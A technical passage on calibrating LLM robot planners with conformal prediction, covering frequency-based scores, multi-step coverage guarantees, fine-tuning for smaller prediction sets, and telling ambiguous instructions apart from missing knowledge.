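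Ties are the main drawback of frequency scores. Twenty draws allow only 21 different scores, and every option tied at the threshold enters the set. In an ablation by Su and colleagues on trivia questions, frequency alone gave the largest sets and the most excess coverage at every error rate they tried. At ε = 0.2, it kept nearly 6.5 answers per question. Adding two tie-breakers reduced this to 4.27. One is the entropy of the sampled answers, which measures how scattered they are and helps separate questions where the model is confident from those where it is not. The other is each answer's similarity in meaning to the most frequent answer. The weights of both tie-breakers have to be tuned on additional held-out data.

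With the tie-breakers, sampling roughly matched token probabilities on Llama-2-13B. On the trivia questions, sets averaged 2.19 answers with sampling and 2.25 with token probabilities. Sampling did worse on a set of web search questions at ε = 0.35, averaging 5.33 answers against 4.61. These models are old, but the sampling-based score is still current. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) gives it as the choice when token probabilities are unavailable.

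### When the right option never comes up

An option that the model never draws has a frequency of zero and the worst possible score, 1. Suppose a robot maker calibrates on N = 99 kitchen scenarios with 20 draws each, and the right option never appears in 12 of the scenarios. With ε = 0.15, the threshold is the 85th-lowest score. The other 87 scenarios have scores below 1, so the threshold is also below 1. If it is 0.95, an option needs at least one draw in 20 to enter the set.

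A person now asks for the bowl in the microwave and means the plastic one, but the planner answers "metal" all 20 times.

| Option | Draws | Score | In the set at q = 0.95? | In the set at q = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal bowl in the microwave | 20 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Plastic bowl in the microwave | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| Plastic bowl in the sink | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| Apple in the microwave | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
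| An option not listed here | 0 | 1 | no | yes |

The robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave. No threshold below 1 would have included the plastic bowl, and a threshold of 1 includes every option, because the right step and the absurd ones all have a count of zero. Token probabilities might have separated them. If the plastic bowl had a probability of 0.03 and each of the last three options 0.001, a threshold of 0.98 would keep the two options that put a bowl in the microwave and drop the rest. An option with a probability of 0.03 has a 54 per cent chance of never appearing in 20 draws (0.97²⁰ = 0.54). It takes 99 draws to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

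The missing answers also limit which targets are worth setting. At ε = 0.10, the rank is 90, the threshold is 1, and the robot shows the person all five options every time. In general, if the right option is missing from the draws in m of N calibration scenarios, the threshold stays below 1 only when

ε ≥ (m + 1)/(N + 1),

which is 0.13 here. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, give almost the same floor, m/(N + 1), for question answering. Their sets can contain only answers that the model has sampled, so a missing answer gets an infinite score and no threshold at all can bring it back. They draw 20 answers for four-option questions and 50 for questions that mostly have ten options. They also keep the cases with missing answers in the calibration set. Dropping them would lower the threshold and give a guarantee only for cases in which the right answer turns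 up, and a robot has no way of recognising those.

### Rewording the prompt, or asking for a number

The software can vary the prompt instead of repeating it. For the 20-prompt method that Ren and colleagues compared with KnowNo, they kept the options fixed and gave each prompt a different selection from a pool of 20 worked examples. The count then reflects how much the answer depends on incidental features of the prompt, even for a model that always answers the same prompt in the same way. Shuffling the options each time would also average out letter bias. Options can still tie or receive a count of zero, but averaging token probabilities over the prompts, where these are available, avoids most ties and zeros. Ren and colleagues left combining this method with conformal prediction to future work, so their trials do not show how large its calibrated sets would be.

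Asking the model to state a number for each option takes much less computation. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, models tend to give high, rounded numbers that depend on the prompt's wording. Rounding affects the prediction sets because no threshold can separate options with the same score. Suppose a planner gives both the right step and its main rival 90 out of 100 in most ambiguous scenarios. If the minimum score for inclusion is 90, both enter the set and the robot asks for help. If the minimum is slightly higher, both drop out and the set may be empty.

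### How well the scores work for agents

Most of the evidence comes from question answering. Xu and colleagues compared confidence scores for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, on six question sets, using the same 0.5-to-1 scale as above. Averaged over the six sets, perplexity scored 0.66, a measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning scored 0.63, and the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true scored 0.58. On school mathematics, all three scored between 0.52 and 0.55, close to guessing. Their own score, which a separate trained model computes from Gemma's internal activations, ranged from 0.71 to 0.86. Wang and colleagues also use internal activations, and find the clearest gains when the test questions come from a different field than the calibration questions. Both methods need access to the model's activations, so they can't be used with a closed model.

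*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* followed four models acting as agents through runs of up to 50 steps and compared their stated confidence with the outcomes. Stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only at late steps. These results suggest that a single threshold on stated confidence may be unreliable for a robot doing a long task, although the study did not test conformal sets. The study's core collection of 120 papers contains no work on planning that relies on stated confidence, so there is little other evidence.

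Counting matching samples is harder when the agent writes free-form actions instead of letters. Two differently written database queries may do the same thing, and the same command may have a different effect after the scene has changed. Disagreement between samples may also be harmless. A robot that has to clear three toys can start with any of them, but 20 samples split among the three toys would look like uncertainty.

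### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which changes what a letter's probability means. The overall probability of a letter is an average over all the reasoning texts r that the model might write:

p(letter) = Σ p(r) × p(letter | r).

Suppose 70 per cent of these texts end in favour of the plastic bowl and 30 per cent in favour of the metal one. Once a text ends with "so the plastic bowl is the safe choice", the matching letter may have a probability of 0.99. The score from a single run therefore shows near certainty for whichever bowl that text favoured and doesn't reflect the 70–30 split.

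The scores used for calibration are then about 0.01 in 70 per cent of such scenarios and 0.99 or more in the rest. As with the overconfident planner described earlier, the robot asks almost every time at a target of 85 per cent and never at 65 per cent. Sampling complete runs and counting how often each conclusion occurs would recover the split, but each of the 20 samples would be a long text instead of one letter. Reasoning need not have this effect if the model uses it to identify what the instruction leaves open before choosing, as in the introspective planning of Liang and colleagues.

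### Training the planner for smaller sets

*CoFineLLM* changes the model instead of the way of reading it. The method adds a second term to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_CE + λ L_CP.

The first term, cross-entropy, is the average of −log p for the right action, and pushes that probability up. The second depends on the cutoff c = 1 − q, the lowest probability that gets an action into the prediction set. For each training step it is

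max(0, p_rival − c) if the right action is in the set, and 0 otherwise,

where p_rival is the probability of the strongest wrong action. With the cutoff of 0.28 from the first kitchen example, it works out as follows.

| Right action | Strongest rival | Right action in the set? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.37 | yes | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | yes | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | no | 0 |

In the last row the model is wrong, and cross-entropy alone corrects it. The penalty applies only when the set contains both the right action and another one, which is when the robot would ask an avoidable question. A condition that switches abruptly gives no useful gradient, so the software replaces it with a smooth S-shaped curve.

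An earlier loss, designed for image classifiers, penalised large prediction sets whether or not they contained the right action, and had no cross-entropy term. It failed completely here because the untrained planner was confident and wrong, which left the loss almost flat. After training, the robot still asked for help at every step.

The tests used BabyAI-Text, a simulated grid world described in text. An agent with six possible actions, such as "turn left" and "pick up", receives missions like "put the yellow ball next to the red key". The team fine-tuned Gemma3-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on 4,000 missions with a 95 per cent target. They used 400 missions for calibration and 400 for testing, and compared the result with the same model trained on cross-entropy alone.

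| Target | Steps with help, cross-entropy only | Steps with help, *CoFineLLM* | Missions without help, cross-entropy only | Missions without help, *CoFineLLM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

Before any fine-tuning, the robot asked for help at every step, so ordinary training accounts for most of the improvement at the 95 per cent target, and the new term adds three percentage points. That last gain nearly disappears at 96 per cent. Both trained models produced correct plans in 98.7 per cent of missions against the target of 95, more than the bound on excess coverage would suggest, possibly because several action sequences can complete a mission but the calibration data record only one. On 80 missions in a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire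 hydrants and cars, the new term cut requests for help from 11.7 to 6.0 per cent of steps. It is not yet known whether a large model in a real kitchen would gain as much.

Fine-tuning makes the old threshold invalid because new weights change the score function, which the coverage proof assumes is fixed. Suppose the cutoff was 0.28 and training makes the planner more decisive, so that the right step now scores below 0.28 in 20 per cent of scenarios. Keeping that cutoff would give 80 per cent coverage when the user asked for 85. *CoFineLLM* therefore recomputes the threshold at regular intervals during training and calibrates the finished model again before use. That last calibration needs fresh cases, because the cases used to set the threshold during training have influenced the weights. A threshold also becomes invalid when a provider updates a hosted model, or when someone edits the prompt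 or changes the number of draws.

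## Guarantees for one step and for a whole episode

Calibration controls the error rate for the kind of case it uses, so calibrating on single decisions gives a guarantee about single decisions. But a robot that sorts three toys or follows a route through a building makes several decisions in a row, and one wrong decision can spoil the whole task.

### Three claims about the same robot

Suppose an episode has T steps. At step t, let y_t be the right answer and C_t the prediction set the robot builds. A designer could offer any of three guarantees.

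| Claim | Quantity that is at least 1−ε |
|---|---|
| One-step coverage | For a given step t, the probability that C_t contains y_t |
| Average coverage | The expected fraction of an episode's steps at which C_t contains y_t |
| Whole-episode coverage | The probability that C_t contains y_t at every step from 1 to T |

Whole-episode coverage implies average coverage at the same level or higher. The fraction of steps covered is 1 in an episode without a miss and at least 0 in any other, so its expected value is at least the probability of no misses. The converse is false. If a robot's sets contain the right answer at nine steps of every ten-step episode and miss it at the tenth, its average coverage is 90 per cent and its whole-episode coverage is zero.

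One-step coverage is also compatible with a wide range of whole-episode coverage. Take 100 episodes of ten steps, with 95 per cent coverage at each step. Each step then has five misses, 50 in all. If the same five episodes contain all the misses, 95 episodes have none. If the misses are independent, about 60 episodes have none, because 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599. If no two misses fall in the same episode, only 50 have none. Without knowing how the misses depend on one another, the designer can promise only the last figure. It follows from the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the probabilities of a miss at each step, here 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

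*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives a starker example with two steps that each succeed half the time. If both succeed when the same coin lands heads, the agent completes half its tasks, but if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it completes none. Multiplying the two rates gives a quarter in both cases. According to Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, the product is a valid lower bound if each step's chance of a miss is at most ε given that no earlier step has missed. Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee this because it averages over episodes with and without earlier misses.

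### Why pooling the steps fails

Steps from exchangeable episodes are not necessarily exchangeable, so 100 episodes of ten steps can't simply be pooled into 1,000 calibration cases. Two steps from one episode share a kitchen, an instruction and a history, so their scores tend to be alike. Suppose the pooled list holds two steps from kitchen A and the new step comes from kitchen B. Swapping the new step with one of those two would separate the matching pair, which changes the joint probability. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) makes the same point about pupils sampled from several classrooms.

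Unequal episode lengths cause a further distortion. Suppose 100 episodes have 19 easy steps each and another 100 have a single hard step, and the right answer always scores higher at a hard step than at an easy one. The pooled list has 2,000 scores, 1,900 of them from easy steps. With ε = 0.10, the threshold is the 1,801st lowest score, which comes from an easy step. The sets contain the right answer at about 95 per cent of easy steps and at none of the hard steps. If new episodes are equally likely to be long or short, average coverage per episode is about 47 per cent.

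Lee and colleagues fix this by giving every group the same total weight, so each step of a 19-step episode counts one nineteenth as much as the step in a one-step episode. Their theorem also requires exchangeability within each group, but successive steps of a task aren't exchangeable. A designer can avoid this problem by drawing one step at random from each episode, which leaves one score per episode. The guarantee then holds for a randomly drawn step of a new episode. This is average coverage, so it still doesn't limit how many episodes contain a miss.

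### Splitting the failure level over the steps

One way to cover a whole episode is to give each of the T steps its own threshold and a failure level of ε/T. For example, the designer sets the threshold for step 3 using the step-3 scores from the N calibration episodes. These scores are exchangeable with the new episode's step-3 score because each episode contributes only one. The probability of a miss at any given step is then at most ε/T, so by the union bound the probability of a miss anywhere in the episode is at most ε.

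For 90 per cent coverage over ten steps, each step gets a failure level of 0.01 and needs 99 per cent coverage. By the rule N ≥ 1/ε − 1, this takes at least 99 calibration episodes, and in general

N ≥ T/ε − 1.

Statisticians call this split a Bonferroni correction. *Conformal Time-series Forecasting* (Stankeviciute, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2021) used it for forecasts several time steps ahead, and motion planners apply it to the forecast positions of pedestrians. The correction needs no assumption about how the time steps depend on one another (see the survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data*, 2022).

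The split allows for the worst case, in which no two misses fall in the same episode. If the steps were known to be independent, each could have a failure level of 1 − 0.9^(1/10) = 0.0105, barely more than 0.01. The split is much stricter than necessary only when misses cluster. If they all fell in the same episodes, 90 per cent coverage at each step would be enough.

Misses cluster more in some tasks than in others. Li split ε = 0.10 over two decisions by language models, which first classified network traffic and then identified the type of attack. The correlation between misses at the two steps ranged from about 0 to 0.78, apparently because some traffic was hard to judge at both. Coverage of both steps averaged 92.7 per cent, so with only two steps the split was only slightly more conservative than the 90 per cent target required.

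### One score per episode

Worst-score calibration reduces each episode to a single number, the highest score that any of its right answers receives:

S = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_T).

An episode whose right answers score 0.08, 0.41 and 0.15 contributes its worst score, 0.41. The designer sorts the N worst scores and takes the threshold q at the usual rank. If the episodes are exchangeable, so are their worst scores, and a new episode's worst score is then at most q with probability at least 1−ε. For ε = 0.10, the designer needs at least nine episodes, each of any length.

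KnowNo uses this score for tasks with several steps, and *CoFineLLM* also uses it. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends KnowNo's approach to teams whose robots choose their actions in turn. Three robots acting over six time steps make 18 decisions, and splitting ε = 0.10 across them would require at least 179 calibration missions.

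The worst-score threshold also adapts to clustering. If ten steps are independent and equally hard, the 90 per cent point of the worst score is the 98.95 per cent point of a single step's score, so the threshold is about as strict as under splitting. If hard episodes are hard throughout, the threshold can lie near the 90 per cent point of a single step's score. The drawback is that every step shares one threshold. If choosing which toy to pick up is easy for a robot but choosing the plate is hard, the plate decisions will determine q, and the sets for picking up may include options that a separate threshold would have excluded.

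*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) compares the methods on software that finds names in news text, links them to a knowledge base and assigns them types. When the target was 90 per cent joint coverage across all three stages, calibrating each stage separately at 90 per cent gave 86.5 per cent, splitting gave 93.4 per cent and using the worst score gave 96.4 per cent, with equal average set sizes. When the target was 80 per cent, splitting gave 88.7 per cent, but using the worst score gave 76.6 per cent, which is below the target.

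These results are hard to reconcile with the theory. With 1,000 calibration cases and no ties, worst-score coverage should average between 90 and 90.1 per cent at the first target and at least 80 per cent at the second. Kotte also computes the scores from each stage's top answer instead of the labelled one, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often the sets contain the true answer, and the main support for the worst score is its proof.

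One practical advantage of splitting is that it works when nobody can obtain scores for all the steps from the same episodes, a situation Li considers common when the components come from different vendors.

### Applying the threshold one step at a time

The worst score belongs to a complete episode, but a robot at its first step has not yet seen the later ones. Ren and colleagues show that this does not matter. Consider the set of all answer sequences whose worst score is at most q. The robot cannot write this set down in advance. But a maximum is at most q exactly when every term is:

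max(s₁, …, s_T) ≤ q if and only if s_t ≤ q for every t.

A sequence therefore belongs to the set exactly when each of its answers belongs to the corresponding C_t, built with the same q. The robot can build C₁ from its first observation, act, observe again and build C₂. With probability at least 1−ε, all of these sets contain the right answer.

As in a single-step task, a robot with a reliable helper can choose wrongly only if the set lacks the right answer. The probability that this ever happens during an episode is at most ε. The 75 per cent target in the sorting task also applied to whole trials.

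The guarantee limits how often the robot fails, but not how often it asks for help. Li warns against confusing the two, because a set can contain the right answer and still have several members. A longer task gives the robot more occasions to ask and requires a higher threshold, which makes each set larger. The chance of at least one question per episode therefore tends to rise with T.

### What happens after a mistake

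The proof depends on how the designer collects calibration episodes. At each step a person labels the right action, and the robot carries it out before the next observation, even if the planner would have chosen another. Yuan and colleagues collect their episodes this way too. In use, however, a robot sometimes acts wrongly and then faces a scene unlike any in the calibration set, such as a doughnut on the wrong plate, so exchangeability would seem to fail after a mistake.

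The guarantee survives because it concerns only the time up to the first miss. The argument, spelled out, has three parts.

1. For the new scenario, imagine a reference episode in which the robot takes the right action at every step. The same procedure produced the calibration episodes, so the reference episode is exchangeable with them. With probability at most ε, it contains a step whose right answer scores above q.
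2. While the sets contain the right answer, the robot takes the right action, alone or with help. The real episode and the reference episode are therefore identical so far.
3. They can diverge only after a step whose set lacks the right answer. That step occurs in both episodes, and the bound of ε already counts it as a failure.

The guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the miss. The robot may not notice its error, and its next prediction sets may contain no sensible action. Misses also count equally, whether they lead to a misplaced doughnut or a fire in the microwave. The argument also fails if the robot leaves the reference episode without a miss, for example by dropping a toy or following a wrong answer from the helper.

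Calibrating on the robot's own runs would include its mistakes in the data, but the calibration would be circular. The threshold q determines when the robot asks for help, which affects the scenes it reaches, and the scores from those scenes determine q. Episodes made up of correct actions avoid this because they do not depend on q.

### When several sequences are right

A robot that has to pick up a blue, a yellow and a green block can start with any of them. In a single-step task, KnowNo scores the most probable acceptable option. In a longer task, the acceptable options at step 2 depend on the action at step 1, since a robot that has already picked up the blue block should not try to pick it up again.

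Ren and colleagues therefore arrange the right sequences as a tree. At each step, starting with the first, they keep the acceptable action to which the planner assigns the highest probability and discard the sequences that don't take it, until one branch remains. They treat that branch as the right sequence, so the proof for a single right sequence applies to it.

When the robot acts alone, it stays on this branch as long as its action is acceptable. A set that contains any acceptable option also contains the most probable acceptable one, so if the set's only option is acceptable, it is the one on the branch. When the robot asks for help, the person's answer can take it off the branch. Suppose the set contains the blue and the yellow block, both acceptable, and the planner gives blue the higher probability. A person who answers "yellow" has made no mistake, but the robot moves to a branch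 that the calibration did not include, and the proof does not cover the remaining steps. Ren and colleagues rank the options by probability and ask the person to choose the highest-ranked acceptable one. Someone who would rather have the yellow block first may not follow that instruction.

Yuan and colleagues want the set to contain every acceptable option, so they take the worst score over all steps and over all acceptable options at each step. With their score, the block-sorting robot would ask which block to take first even if the order didn't matter to anyone. The larger sets don't solve the branching problem, because each calibration episode still follows one sequence. A user who tends to choose differently will lead the robot to other scenes, where scores may be higher.

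### Pooled steps and worst scores on indoor routes

Feliren and colleagues compared pooled and worst-score calibration on simulated agents that follow route instructions through scanned buildings. At each step the agent moves to another viewpoint or stops. Their method, ENCP, divides each score by 2 − p_max, where p_max is the probability of the agent's top action, and then takes the worst scaled score on each route. An action enters the set if its original score is at most q(2 − p_max), so the sets become more inclusive when the agent is unsure. The coverage proof still applies because the designer fixes this formula before calibration.

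The team calibrated on buildings the agents had seen in training and tested on unseen ones. The figures below are for the DUET agent on the Room-to-Room dataset, with one minus the probability as the original score.

| Target | Pooled steps: average coverage | Pooled steps: set size | ENCP: average coverage | ENCP: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.854 | 2.6 | 0.965 | 6.7 |
| 0.80 | 0.729 | 1.4 | 0.936 | 6.1 |
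| 0.70 | 0.608 | 1.0 | 0.897 | 5.2 |

At the lowest target, the pooled sets had shrunk to about one action, so an agent using them would hardly ever ask for help. Pooling tends to shrink sets this way when most steps are easy. Suppose the top action is correct at 95 per cent of steps, independently, and scores 0 when it is correct, as it does under two of the score functions the team tried. With a 70 per cent target, the pooled threshold is 0 and only the top action enters the set. But only about 60 per cent of ten-step routes have a worst score of 0, so the worst-score threshold is above 0.

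ENCP exceeds the coverage targets in the table partly because it is designed to cover whole routes, while the table reports average coverage. This higher coverage requires sets more than twice as large, and seven possible directions are a lot for a person to choose from.

Pooling steps explains only part of the shortfall, because the change of buildings also makes the episodes themselves non-exchangeable. Whole-route coverage isolates the effect of the buildings. When Feliren and colleagues drew calibration and test routes at random from one pool, ENCP's mean whole-route coverage over 300 splits stayed within 0.0017 of the target in all six combinations of agent and dataset. It fell below the target in five of the six when the test buildings were unseen. The exception was the HAMT agent on the REVERIE dataset, which was also the only combination where pooled steps reached their targets. Shift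 between buildings, a general problem for calibrated robots, therefore probably explains much of the pooled shortfall too.

Feliren and colleagues also let DUET ask for help in unseen buildings whenever its set exceeded a size limit.

| DUET asks when the set has | Routes completed | Ask rate |
|---|---|---|
| (never asks) | 71.2% | 0 |
| more than 15 actions | 76.9% | 6.4% |
| more than 8 actions | 91.1% | 32.3% |
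| more than 1 action | 98.8% | 68.7% |

The paper does not state whether the ask rate counts steps or routes. The helper was the simulator, which had access to the goal and the whole map and never made a mistake. The paper also reports results on the same routes used to try the size limits, so a limit chosen in advance might do less well.

Feliren and colleagues warn that their theorem does not cover these assisted routes, because each intervention changes what the agent observes next. KnowNo's proof can cover help because its calibration episodes consist of right actions and the robot asks whenever several options remain. An agent that asks for help only when its set has more than eight actions follows its own top choice when the set has two to eight. It can then take a wrong turn even though every set so far has contained the right action.

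## Ambiguous instructions, ignorant models and incapable robots

Asking a question whenever the prediction set is large works only if a person can supply what the robot lacks. A person can do this when the instruction leaves a choice open. But a question is a poor remedy when the planner lacks a fact, the camera has missed something, or the robot has no motion that would complete the task.

### Four kitchens with the same prediction set

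Suppose a person says "put the bowl in the microwave" in four different kitchens. In each one, the planner gives one option a probability of 0.48 and another 0.37, and an option needs at least 0.28 to enter the set.

| What is missing | The kitchen | Options in the set | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's goal | A plastic and a ceramic bowl, both microwave-safe | Plastic bowl, ceramic bowl | Ask |
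| General knowledge | A plastic and a metal bowl, and a model unaware that metal can spark | Plastic bowl, metal bowl | Look up the fact or reason about it |
| A better view | Two grey bowls, one of them steel, seen from across the room | Left bowl, right bowl | Look again |
| A motion that works | One plastic bowl, which the gripper usually tips over | Bowl in the microwave, none of the above | Request a demonstration |

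The robot computes the set from the scores alone, so it gets a set of two in all four kitchens. Asking works well in the first. In the second, one of the choices the robot offers the person is a fire hazard. In the third, the robot interrupts someone to learn what it could have seen by moving closer. In the fourth, the person confirms the bowl and the robot tips it over. A smaller set would be no more informative, since an overconfident planner could produce a set of one in every kitchen.

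### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome and would remain. According to *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025), researchers usually apply conformal prediction to classifiers that can represent only aleatoric uncertainty.

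*What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with two artificial clusters of points, one for each class, and a test point halfway between them. As the clusters move together, the model has more evidence near the test point, so epistemic uncertainty falls. The classes also overlap more, so aleatoric uncertainty rises. The predicted probabilities at the test point stay equal throughout, so no measure computed from them alone can detect the change. To detect it, Zargarbashi and colleagues estimate how far the prediction would shift if the model also trained on the test point with a given label, since a prediction that shifts easily rests on little evidence. This estimate requires access to the model's parameters, which the user of a closed planner does not have.

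Whether a robot's uncertainty is reducible depends on which sources of information the robot can use. General training cannot reveal which of two safe bowls a person wants today, so the uncertainty looks irreducible, but the robot can remove it by asking one question. The person's habits may reduce it too. In *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026), a robot compares the tasks a person does alone with those they hand over. When a university receptionist says "assist the student", the robot suggests escorting the student to the washroom, because this receptionist tends to request help with tasks that involve walking. Similarly, the material of a grey bowl may be impossible to determine from one photograph but easy to determine if the robot can move its camera.

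### Separating the person's goal from everything else

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, sort uncertainty by its source. A language model proposes several readings of what the user wants, then estimates the probability of each next action under each reading. Let H be entropy, which is 0 for a certain choice and 1 bit for an even choice between two actions. Then

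H(average over readings) = disagreement between readings + average H within a reading.

In the kitchen with two safe bowls, the person could want the plastic bowl or the ceramic one. In the kitchen with two grey bowls, the person might want to heat soup or thaw berries, but for either task the robot needs the bowl that isn't steel, and it can't tell which one that is.

| Kitchen | Under reading 1 | Under reading 2 | Average | Disagreement | Within a reading |
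|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two safe bowls | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Two grey bowls | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |

A conformal set built from the averages would be the same in both rows. If disagreement between readings exceeds a threshold, Li and colleagues have the agent ask the user about the goal. Otherwise, the agent checks the facts if the uncertainty within readings exceeds a second threshold, and acts if it doesn't. It asks first because the goal may determine which facts are worth checking.

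They tested this on customer-service software agents for shops and airlines. Of the 19,022 events they analysed, 89.1 per cent concerned information about the world and 10.9 per cent information from the user. That balance may differ in a kitchen, where no database lists the material of every bowl. Their method achieved an average task success of 28.17 per cent, 4.57 percentage points above the best earlier method. The thresholds come from tuning on separate tasks and carry no coverage guarantee. For a robot, the second term would still combine missing knowledge, a poor view and a lack of skill.

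Li and colleagues call the disagreement "aleatoric" and the remainder "epistemic", but describe these as working labels. In the older literature, "disagreement" usually means disagreement between plausible models, which is a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

### What counts as an ambiguous instruction

Roboticists do not use the word "ambiguity" consistently either. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) propose to reserve it for instructions with two or more distinct meanings, such as "pick up the apple" when several apples are on the table. An instruction is vague if a word in it has no sharp boundary, as in "clean this table thoroughly". The robot is uncertain if it lacks information, for example because it can't see the toy car it should fetch from under the table. One instruction can have several of these problems. For example,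 "move closer to the table" is both ambiguous and vague in a room with two tables.

Sun and colleagues find that KnowNo handles ambiguity and uncertainty but overlooks vagueness. This may be partly because it uses a short list of options, which can name every apple but can't naturally capture degrees of cleanliness.

In *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026) call an instruction unambiguous only if it identifies one target, or one fixed group of targets, in the actual scene and its verb has no conflicting readings. This definition does not depend on a model's confidence. They collected 22,081 instructions for 703 scanned indoor scenes and kept only those on which three annotators agreed, which excludes many borderline cases.

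Without training on these data, the best system classified 66 per cent of the instructions correctly, compared with 52.5 per cent for calling every instruction ambiguous. One video model recognised 98 per cent of the clear instructions but no more than 6 per cent of any ambiguous type. Another recognised at least 88 per cent of each ambiguous type but only 21 per cent of the clear instructions. The video models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. After fine-tuning, all the systems scored between 77 and 85 per cent. A designer could use labels like these to check whether large prediction sets coincide with ambiguous instructions.

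### Worked rationales for missing knowledge

Introspective planning, the method of Liang and colleagues, mainly addresses the kitchen example in which the model lacks knowledge about metal. Before deployment, they build a store of 400 tasks with explanations. For each task, the model proposes options, a person supplies the valid ones, and the model then explains why they are valid. In earlier methods, the model wrote its explanations without being given the valid options, and Liang and colleagues found that those explanations were often misleading.

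For a new instruction, the software retrieves the three stored tasks with the most similar instructions and adds their rationales to the prompt before the model reasons about its own options. The store must not contain the calibration tasks; otherwise the model could retrieve the answer to a task it was scoring.

Liang and colleagues also introduced measures of whether the robot's questions make sense. If someone asks for a soda and the set contains Coke, Sprite and an apple, an ordinary success rate counts the resulting question as correct. Their measures include:

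- the over-ask rate, the share of clear instructions about which the robot asks;
- the over-step rate, the share of the robot's confident decisions that are wrong;
- the exact set rate, the share of sets that contain all the valid options and no others;
- the contamination rates, the shares of sets with an option that does not fit the instruction or is unsafe.

Their safety benchmark adds trays, pans, electronic devices and an oven to the kitchen tasks. The figures below come from the GPT-4 Turbo experiment described earlier, which had 200 test cases.

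| Method | Exact set | Set has an option that does not fit | Set has an unsafe option | Robot acts unsafely without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 37.5% | 51.0% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| Introspective planning, calibrated | 58.0% | 27.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Introspective planning, uncalibrated | 93.0% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The rationales clearly improved the robot's questions, but not necessarily the actions it took without asking. With calibration, a smaller share of those actions was wrong than under KnowNo, but the robot also acted alone more often, in up to 37 per cent of cases compared with 22.5 per cent under KnowNo. As a result, the robot acted alone and was wrong in about 8 per cent of all cases with either method. Unsafe actions occurred in only one to three cases per method, too few to compare.

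Liang and colleagues also tested the methods on cases unlike those used for calibration. One test set contained only safety-critical instructions, such as requests to microwave a bowl. Some have one safe answer, as when the choice is between a metal and a plastic bowl. Some have several, as when the bowls are steel, plastic and ceramic, and others are unsafe as stated, such as "place a metal bowl in the microwave". KnowNo's sets contained the intended option in 83 per cent of these cases, but they also contained an unsafe one in 64 per cent. For uncalibrated introspective planning, the figures were 93 and 6 per cent. On another 100 scenes with unfamiliar objects and instructions, uncalibrated introspective planning produced exactly the right set in 84 per cent of cases, against 37 per cent for KnowNo. The tables for these tests leave out the calibrated version of introspective planning, so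 they do not show how well its guarantee would hold on such cases.

The models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-4-1106-preview, date from 2022 and 2023. A 2026 planner is less likely to need a reminder about metal in microwaves, but it may still need one about a particular household's equipment or rules. A more lasting limitation is that the method cannot distinguish between types of uncertainty, which Liang and colleagues describe as a concern for safety-critical use. If several options remain after the reasoning, the robot asks for help, whatever the cause.

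### Choosing between acting, asking and learning

A robot that lacks the skill for a task needs a different remedy. Yuan and colleagues call their method uncertainty-aware policy steering.

1. A learned motion policy proposes ten action sequences for the current scene.
2. A world model, a network that predicts future camera images from actions, generates the likely outcome of each sequence.
3. A vision-language model describes each outcome in a sentence, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". The software merges sentences with the same meaning and adds "none of the above".
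4. Another vision-language model scores the options, and the calibrated threshold turns the scores into a set.
5. If the set contains one outcome, the robot executes a motion that leads to it. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question, rewrites the instruction to include the answer and scores the options again. If it contains only "none of the above", a person takes over by remote control, and the robot later learns from the corrections.

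Each call to the policy covers a movement too short to tell the outcomes apart. The software therefore feeds the last predicted image back to the policy, gets the next movement and repeats this until the predicted sequence is long enough to judge.

The scores are sums over possible user intents:

p(option) = Σ p(intent given the instruction) × p(option given that intent).

Suppose a person says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten imagined motions end in the right hole. A model that scores the options directly tends to give the right hole a high score, because no other hole is on the list. Suppose instead that the model first assigns probability 0.6 to the user being right-handed and 0.4 to the user being left-handed. It then gives 0.95 to the right hole for a right-handed user, and 0.95 to "none of the above" for a left-handed one. Overall, the right hole scores 0.6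 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, and "none of the above", which means the robot has no suitable motion, scores the remaining 0.41.

Yuan and colleagues computed these scores from probabilities that the model stated as numbers, which worked better than token probabilities in their tests. Step-by-step reasoning without separate intents led to questions in nearly every case.

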